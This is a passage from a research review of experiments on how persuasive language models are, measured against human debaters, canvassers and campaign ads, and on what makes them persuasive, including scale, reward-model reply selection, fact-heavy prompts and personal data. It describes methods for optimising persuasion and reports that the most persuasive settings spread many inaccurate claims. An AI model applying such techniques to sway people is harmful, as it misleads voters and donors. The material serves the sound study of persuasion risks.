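Adding retrieval to the divided systems raised the readers' scores for all three models. It lowered the debate scores for GPT-4o and Grok 3 but raised them for Mistral Medium. Retrieved material may therefore make a case sound better without making it harder to defeat. Three models are too few for confidence in this conclusion, and Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

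A more basic problem with the "logical" ranking is that each LLM system judged for itself whether it had made a concession that lost the debate, so a system that never admitted defeat could outrank one that gave way to a good argument. No independent judge assessed whether the premises supported the claims. The highest-ranked LLM system, Mistral Medium on its own, also never debated a student.

The readers' ranking is based on more data, though individual readers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.19 on a measure similar to kappa). But it compares the models with students, some of whom said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, so it doesn't show how the models would do against experts. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may argue better.

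As in IBM's tests, the readers judged the arguments and didn't report whether their own views on immigration or welfare had changed.

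## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders and advertising

Other experiments measure how much AI and human persuaders change people's own opinions. The first found little difference. More recent ones, with newer models and longer conversations, have found that AI changes opinions more than even professional persuaders do, although most of the change disappears within months.

### Early results: roughly a draw

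*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) screened 112 papers available by May 2025 and kept the seven that compared a model directly with human persuaders and reported enough figures to calculate an effect. These gave 12 comparisons, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The meta-analysis found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders. AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations on average, and values from −0.05 to 0.09 were reasonably compatible with the data.

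Although the average is near zero, individual results may differ widely in both directions. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments had little in common. Some showed people a short GPT-3 message about vaccination and asked how effective it seemed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans tried to steer quiz takers towards a given answer, and Claude succeeded more often (67.5% against 59.9%). *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* compared the model with human debaters. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't tied.

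Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, topic and format. When they considered all three together, AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about 0.49 standard deviations. But they were estimating five effects from only 12 results, and the same analysis found the GPT-3 models more persuasive than the GPT-4 models. They warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

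Few of these experiments used professional persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which is not one of the seven, did compare GPT-4's messages with messages from political consultants. In it, 4,955 US Democrats and Republicans read messages for or against three statements, about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. In some messages GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of the reader's own party, on the theory that people listen more readily to their own side. These messages were about as persuasive as GPT-4's ordinary ones, possibly because readers could tell which party the model was imitating only 46% of the time.

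The ordinary messages nevertheless beat the consultants' by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a statement, and by 2.4 when arguing against one. The model and the consultants did about equally well on left-wing positions, so nearly all of this lead came from right-wing ones, such as the claim that US elections are rigged. This may be because GPT-4 was unusually good at writing right-wing messages, or because the consultants were unusually bad at it.

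### Voters choosing between candidates

Many people have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy, so elections are a harder test of persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in three countries for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and assigned each at random to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the voter's own views.

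Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the conversations lasted about six minutes. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the larger shift was about four times the effect of video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less.

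If 3.9 points is four times the effect of an advertisement, the advertisement moved people by about one point, and both effects are small. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump, and one of the researchers told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect". The figure for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants and procedures, so the factor of four is only a rough estimate.

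Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is hard to say what would happen in a real campaign. The warning may have put them on their guard, since advance notice roughly halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But real voters can leave the conversation at any time, which could make the AI less persuasive in a campaign.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

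A fairer comparison assigns people from the same pool to a chatbot or an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested seven models on a total of 19,145 participants. The first made this comparison and covered two issues. One was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants discussed it with a chatbot that argued in favour, some watched a 30- to 60-second video making the same case, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. On the other issue, the chatbot argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

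The table shows how much each persuader raised the share of people who took its side, compared with the placebo group.

| Persuader (August 2025) | Tuition for immigrants | Against a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 pp | 14.1 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 pp | 11.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 pp | 12.7 pp |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 pp | 5.9 pp (estimated) |

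These figures are much larger than the 3.9 points in the US election experiment, but they measure something different. They count a participant who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" as a full convert, while on a 100-point scale the same person might move only 15 or 20 points.

The tuition result is more reliable than the minimum-wage result, because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate from an earlier study, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 pp. They reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 pp. The four models averaged 13.6 pp, so their advantage over the advertisement is 7.7 pp with the reweighting and 3.9 pp without it.

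The experiment also compares two formats, a conversation and a video. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could answer whatever the participant said, while a speaker in a 30- to 60-second video says perhaps 75 to 150 words. A human volunteer given seven turns might also have beaten the advertisement, so a campaign can use the result to judge which of the two tools is stronger per person reached, but not whether AI argues better than people do.

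An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. That study supplied nearly half the participants in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, so it may account for some of the early parity. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. The change since the earlier study is consistent with this conclusion, but the differences between models are harder to reconcile with it. xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, yet Grok 4 was among the least persuasive models in the first experiment and came last in the second.

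The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement, and the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people to its side, net of the placebo group, followed by GPT-5 (15.6%), Gemini 3 (14.7%) and Grok 4 (11.8%). All four did better when arguing for the more left-wing position. Claude's effect was 26.2 percentage points for left-wing positions and 11.8 for right-wing ones. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to the models, the issues or the participants, because the people who heard left-wing arguments had, by design, started out on the right.

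### AI against trained human persuaders

Advertisements can't respond to the people they are trying to persuade, and the humans in many early experiments had little incentive to try hard. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the best human persuaders they could find and paid them to win. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the work. The four studies ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and involved 295 human persuaders, 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. The results reported here are from the paper's November revision.

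The persuadees came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and earned about £12 an hour. In the first three studies they discussed one of ten British policies, each worded to include a drawback. One was keeping the monarchy despite its expense and the lack of an elected head of state, and others concerned assisted suicide, immigration and the pension age. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person or a machine.

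Study 1 used three groups of human persuaders: ordinary Prolific users, people who had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who had competed at world championships. During the tournament, participants learned only whether they had advanced. The debaters each held about five practice conversations with real persuadees but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000.

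Champion debaters train to convince judges, which isn't quite the same as changing a stranger's mind. For Study 3, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, gave them the issues a week ahead and offered them the same prizes as the tournament winners.

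| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 pp |

The canvassers moved people 6.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did, but the AI moved people nearly twice as far. The canvassers trailed the AI by more than the debaters did, but the studies used different mixes of models, so this doesn't show that the canvassers were worse than the debaters.

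Those models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.6 and 4.1). The researchers instructed all of them to persuade by providing information. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Companies have since released newer models, but these may not be more persuasive, given that Grok 4 did poorly against its rivals in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

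Neither dropouts nor human fatigue explains AI's lead. In the first two studies, slightly fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations than the human ones, which could have biased the comparison in AI's favour, depending on who left. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI stayed ahead even under the assumptions about dropouts least favourable to it. The human persuaders' results also didn't get worse over back-to-back conversations.

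### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 percentage points.

The researchers then handicapped the AI. They set it to match the debaters' pace in Study 1, which meant messages of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds before each one. The delay was simple to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word count. Some ran long and others short. So the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

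next target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the proportion of the planned conversations already finished. If a model has averaged 57 words by the halfway point, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies.

The coached debaters were as persuasive as this slower, terser AI. Because the same models had been ahead without these limits, this is good evidence that AI's advantage in these conversations depends on how much it can write and how quickly. The result is somewhat artificial, because in most chats an AI doesn't have to wait a minute and a half.

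The experiment's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and it stopped the humans from typing while they waited for a reply. A real canvasser working by text message could quickly paste in a prepared answer about pension costs. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have put people at a disadvantage compared with such settings. If so, the interface accounts for some of the 4.1 pp gap.

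### Does the number of claims explain the gap?

A persuader who writes more can also say more. In Studies 1 and 2, the unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average claim density of each of 13 conditions, that is, each type of human or AI persuader, against its average effect. The points fell close to a line, with an R² of 0.89. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for, so claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. (The claims are on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 20 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40.)

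They also ran a regression that adjusted for the number of claims. The difference between AI and human persuaders shrank to about one point in the humans' favour, which could easily be due to chance. The persuadees' ratings also suggest that the AI's information mattered more to them than its company. When the researchers restricted the AI, its scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Its scores for being enjoyable and understanding fell by roughly half that, and people rated it as *more* human.

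This account is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. The correlation rests on only 13 averages, and the persuaders differ in much more than the number of claims they make. The unrestricted AI also wrote longer messages, replied faster and had more room to answer each objection fully. Any of these differences could correlate just as strongly with persuasive effect across the 13 conditions. Adjusting for claims in a regression doesn't solve this problem, because the number of claims is partly a measure of length.

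A pattern among averages may also fail to hold across individual conversations. Suppose the AI makes 37 claims per conversation on average, the debaters make 15, and the AI persuades more. The AI's conversations with 50 claims could still have worked no better than those with 25.

The comparison with the restricted AI was randomised, but it doesn't isolate the effect of claims either, because it changed length and speed together, and the number of claims fell as a result. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to vary the number of claims at random while holding length and speed constant, for example by replacing half the facts about assisted suicide with equally long passages of moral argument.

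Chen and colleagues tested the facts-and-evidence prompt from the 2025 UK experiments and found no benefit over a plain instruction to persuade across all their models. The prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little (20.3 percentage points, against 17.4 with the plain instruction) but nearly halved GPT-5's effect (11.0 against 20.4).

They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavy use of sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship. These are correlations as well, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person already sounds convinced. The model also rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. Still, if AI persuaded mainly by giving many facts, prompting it for facts should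 have made it more persuasive more reliably than it did.

### Persuading people to give money

Study 4 measured donations, because people can agree with a policy statement without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice, an approach that had worked in an earlier experiment.

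The AI, which was given a single instruction, raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with a control conversation. The canvassers, who had raised money for the same charity before, raised donations by 6.6 percentage points, less than a third as much. For every hundred people, that is an extra £21.30 for the AI and £6.60 for the canvassers.

The people being persuaded also rated their partners on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion or helping the person plan how to act. The AI scored higher on all seven, including the six it had not been told to use. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI is good at a broad range of techniques. The scores could equally reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked the conversation rated the AI highly on everything.

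Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can smile and read a person's expression, and where walking away feels rude. They lose these advantages in a chat window, so the experiment compared AI with professionals who knew the cause well but were working outside their usual medium.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees back. Their conversations had typically taken place ten months earlier in the first two studies and about five months earlier in the canvasser studies. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, so the AI kept about 15% of its effect and the humans about 5%. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 pp.

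The persuadees from Study 4 received another £1 and could again donate some of it. This time, having talked to the AI or a canvasser made no detectable difference. That isn't very surprising, since fundraisers normally ask for money during the conversation and don't rely on donors remembering it later.

The follow-up was not preregistered. It also measured opinions only once, so we can't tell whether the effect faded steadily or had mostly gone within a week. This matters to a campaign because an effect that lasts two weeks is far more useful just before a vote than one that lasts a day. The studies don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for later research.

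### Volunteers, text, small sums and strangers

The most obvious objection to these studies is that the people being persuaded had volunteered for paid research and spent about 15 minutes paying attention to a stranger's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that such conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and add that in mass persuasion a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. Volunteering is a poor explanation for AI's lead, because the same kind of volunteer talked to the humans. It is more likely to have inflated the effects of both AI and human persuaders, so the 4.6 pp gap between AI and the debaters is probably a better guide to the world outside than the AI's 12.9 pp effect.

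The persuadees also didn't know when they were talking to an AI, and people might dismiss its arguments if they knew. The authors reply that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect in other research, which agrees with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's findings.

All the conversations took place in text, which favours AI because it can write a paragraph in seconds. People speak much faster than they type, so if AI's advantage comes from how much it writes, speech should narrow the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better by voice or in person, but cite two experiments that suggest the improvement may be small. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In the other, attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither experiment compared people with AI, so this evidence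 is indirect.

Study 4 was meant to answer the objection that stating an opinion requires little of people, but £1 is a small sum, especially when the researchers have just given it to the participants. The researchers concede that the results might differ for votes, large or regular donations and decisions about health. Lin and colleagues' experiment provides partial evidence about votes, and its effects on US voters were much smaller than those on policy opinions.

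The paper offers least in reply to the objection that the human persuaders were strangers. In all four studies, persuadees had never met the human persuaders and would never meet them again. The paper accepts that AI may not have the same advantage over people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A resident who can't decide about free buses may learn more facts from a chatbot, but might still give more weight to a neighbour who has taken the bus to work for twenty years.

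## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

When a chatbot out-persuades a champion debater, the reason could be its size, its training, its instructions or the information it has about the other person. To separate these factors, researchers vary one at random and hold the others constant. In experiments on opinions, the training and prompts that worked best made models give more facts. Giving more facts doesn't seem to have the same advantage when the aim is to get people to act.

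### Testing the ingredients separately

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest study of this kind in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers randomised which model each person talked to, which persuasion strategy its prompt described and whether it had information about that person. In the second and third experiments, they also randomised whether they used extra training to make the model more persuasive.

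The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect. Before the changes, most effects were between 6 and 11 percentage points.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 pp (GPT-4o), 3.6 pp (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
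| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 pp |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| A prompt asking for facts instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 pp |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the later contest with human experts, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that much of the fading happens in the first few weeks.

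### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 percentage points. The cleanest evidence comes from open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, so differences in post-training couldn't explain the results. Among these, each tenfold increase added 1.8 percentage points.

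The pattern was much weaker among commercial models, whose developers each use their own post-training. A tenfold increase added 0.3 pp among these models, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 pp to a gain of 1.9 pp. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 pp for Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest both are considerably larger than GPT-4o. Differences in post-training may also help explain why Grok 4, a very capable model, did so poorly in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

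The study's main evidence that post-training matters more than scale is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o. They differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 percentage points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers assume that the versions differ only in post-training, which is plausible, but OpenAI keeps its methods secret.

The conclusion also depends on the size of the increase in scale. The largest model in the study used roughly 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which corresponds to a difference of between seven and eight points on the researchers' trend line. Scale therefore matters a great deal when comparing a tiny model with a leading one, but less to a company that already has a leading model, because another tenfold increase in computation would be very expensive and would probably add less than two points.

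### Training a system to persuade

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The other method left the persuading model unchanged and used a reward model to choose its replies. The researchers trained the reward model on earlier conversations and people's ratings before and after them, so that it could predict from any point in a conversation how persuaded the person would be. If the topic were free buses, each turn would work like this:

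1. A resident writes, "I'd only take the bus if it came more often." The persuading model drafts 12 replies (20 in the third experiment). One might cite ridership in the next city, another might ask about the resident's commute, and a third might say that more riders would justify more buses.
2. The reward model scores each draft, and the system sends the one with the highest score.
3. The resident answers, and the system drafts and scores a new set of replies.

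The headline figure of 51% comes from applying this method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, so the relative gain was

(8.97 − 5.93) ÷ 5.93 = 0.51.

That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method made a Llama model with fifty times as many parameters 28% more persuasive, but the commercial models only about 6% more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained commercial models write more consistent replies, giving the reward model less to choose between. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same prompt, so they expect a system choosing across several strategies would do better.

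They warn that people with limited computing power could use this method to build highly persuasive systems outside the control of the big developers. But the system in the experiment wasn't really small, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would need an open reward model and similar data, and the researchers didn't test how well that would work.

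### Prompts, facts and politeness

Each prompt described one of eight approaches. The plain prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt, which called for new facts, studies and expert opinions, was 27% more persuasive than the plain one. The next most persuasive were a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies (1.4 percentage points better than the plain prompt) and one that called for debate-style arguments (1.3 points better). Telling stories and appealing to what other people think made almost no difference.

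Two approaches did worse than the plain prompt. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, lost 0.8 pp. Deep canvassing, which draws out the other person's views before arguing, lost 1.5 pp. These techniques may still work well when people use them. A listener may care less about feeling understood by a machine, as the researchers point out, and a nine-minute chat leaves deep canvassing little time for arguments. The storytelling prompt also asked for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, so the model presumably had to invent that person.

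The prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few prompts the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and 75% among commercial models. In their later study, they found that claim density also predicted which human persuaders did better.

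Claim density explains some of the gains better than others. The reward model increased the open models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 pp per claim, that should have added about 0.35 pp, but the gain was 2.3 pp. Perhaps the first few claims in a conversation count for more than later ones. Otherwise, most of the reward model's benefit must have come from something else, such as choosing claims that answered the person's objection. The debate prompt was an exception among the prompts, because in the first set of conversations it produced fewer claims than the information prompt (5.7 against 8.9) but was slightly more persuasive. That difference in persuasiveness could be due to chance.

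Tone is another possible explanation. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models answer posts from ChangeMyView and compared the results with human replies that had won a delta. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the title. The odds that an AI reply conveyed knowledge were about half those for the winning human replies. Even so, paid raters who compared 100 pairs of AI and human replies thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of them.

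This is weak evidence that politeness persuades, because the raters were guessing what would change someone else's mind. They usually favoured the AI's reply over one that had worked, and nobody knows whether the AI's reply would have worked too. The result is better evidence of which arguments people expect to be persuasive.

### More claims, more errors

When models in the *Science* study made more claims, the proportion of errors rose, not just the number. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points but hardly affected persuasion.

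To estimate what a campaign could achieve by combining the most persuasive settings, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose settings should have made them most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. People who had disagreed with the policy at the start moved 26.1 points. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

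These figures come from fact-checking by a version of GPT-4o with web search. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but this comparison used messages from only one of the 19 models.

These findings don't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. A chatbot arguing for free buses might start with accurate ridership figures, then misdescribe studies from other countries and finally invent statistics.

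### Tailoring arguments to the person

Many people worry that AI will use personal data to persuade. The *Science* study tested this in three ways. In the first experiment, some prompts included the participant's starting rating and written reasons for it. In later experiments, models or reward models were also trained on details such as age, party, education and trust in AI. On average, this information added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added a full point.

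*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is often cited as evidence that AI is more persuasive when it has personal details about its audience. In the experiment, 900 people in the US each debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without them. This result can also be expressed as a probability of 64.4%, since odds of 1.812 to 1 give 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644. Without the details, GPT-4 wasn't clearly better than the human opponents. Humans who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

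The original paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the personal details and GPT-4 without them (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attribute that result to a calculation error. They now estimate that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the results are compatible with anything from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but doesn't establish that the personal data was the reason.

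After the correction, the two studies may not conflict. The debate experiment had only about 150 debates in each of its four main conditions, too few to distinguish a large benefit from a very small one. The *Science* study was large enough to measure a benefit of less than half a point.

If personal data did help more in the debates, the format could explain it. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so its choice of point mattered more. Participants also argued for a side the researchers had assigned, so their messages may have revealed little about what they really thought. In the *Science* study, participants gave their own opinions and the model could write at length. A model without a profile could still learn that a resident cared about waiting times if the resident complained about them, so the study measured only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation.

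A one-off message gives the persuader no such chance to learn, so a profile might help more. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024), found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit readers' personality, politics or moral values could influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. How the persuader uses the information may matter as well. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that differences in this use explain why the findings conflict, and notes that many experiments using demographic data keep the same argument and change only the background to fit the reader.

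### Persuading without asking questions

A skilled human persuader might find out what someone wants and then choose the facts that matter to them. This draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs and desires. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 uses this ability to plan what to say.

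They designed a game in which a persuader tries to get someone to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows them all, but the persuadee is missing four. Here is an invented version with bus plans. The persuadee likes frequent buses and low taxes, doesn't care about the third thing, and at first prefers plan C because it is known to make buses more frequent. The four missing facts are:

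- Plan A makes buses more frequent.
- Plan C raises taxes.
- Plan B makes buses more frequent.
- Plan B cuts taxes.

A persuader who wants plan A should reveal only the facts about A and C. Plan A then has one advantage, while C's advantage and drawback cancel out. If the persuader reveals everything, plan B has two advantages and wins.

In the revealed condition, the persuader could see what the persuadee valued and already knew, while in the hidden condition it had to ask or work this out. In the first experiment, the persuadee was a program that always chose the best plan given what it knew. In the second, people played the persuadee using values the researchers had assigned, and in the third, people followed their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. Revealing facts at random would work at most about 10% of the time.

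| Persuadee | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see the program's preferences, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. It took the same approach with people. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it revealed 4.4 facts per game and asked about the other person's knowledge or wishes less than once every two games, yet it succeeded half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same messages, would have chosen o3's plan in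 only 2% of those games.

Given the same information, people almost never chose a worse plan than the program would have, so they weren't simply easier to fool. Many told o3 what they wanted without being asked. When two plans looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while a person could go along with the persuader. When people followed their own values, a persuader could also try to change what they cared about.

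The results with people are uncertain. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden conditions could be due to chance. Moore and colleagues also excluded many games, including more than half of those in the third experiment, mostly because the persuadee's first choice didn't match their values. o3's failure against the program doesn't prove that it can't reason about minds, since it may have had trouble with long plans or with such an unhelpful partner. Newer models may do better.

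Still, the experiments help explain why personal data added so little in the *Science* study. The revealed condition gave o3 the persuadee's exact preferences and the facts they were missing, which made a very large difference against the program. Knowing that a resident is 52 and votes Labour is much less useful for deciding what to tell them about buses.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

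All the experiments so far measured opinions or choices in a game. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes, while a control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

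The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The experiments used different prompts and partly different models and petitions, so the larger increase doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in between. The conversations had a weaker effect on donations. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8p.

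Some versions of the AI were better at changing opinions and others at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, these correlations are very uncertain. By a standard calculation, the 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign.

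The results for information are more telling. In the second experiment, the prompt that asked for facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 pp |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

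Versions of the AI that participants said they learned more from also changed their opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but were no better at getting them to sign (−0.15 and −0.16).

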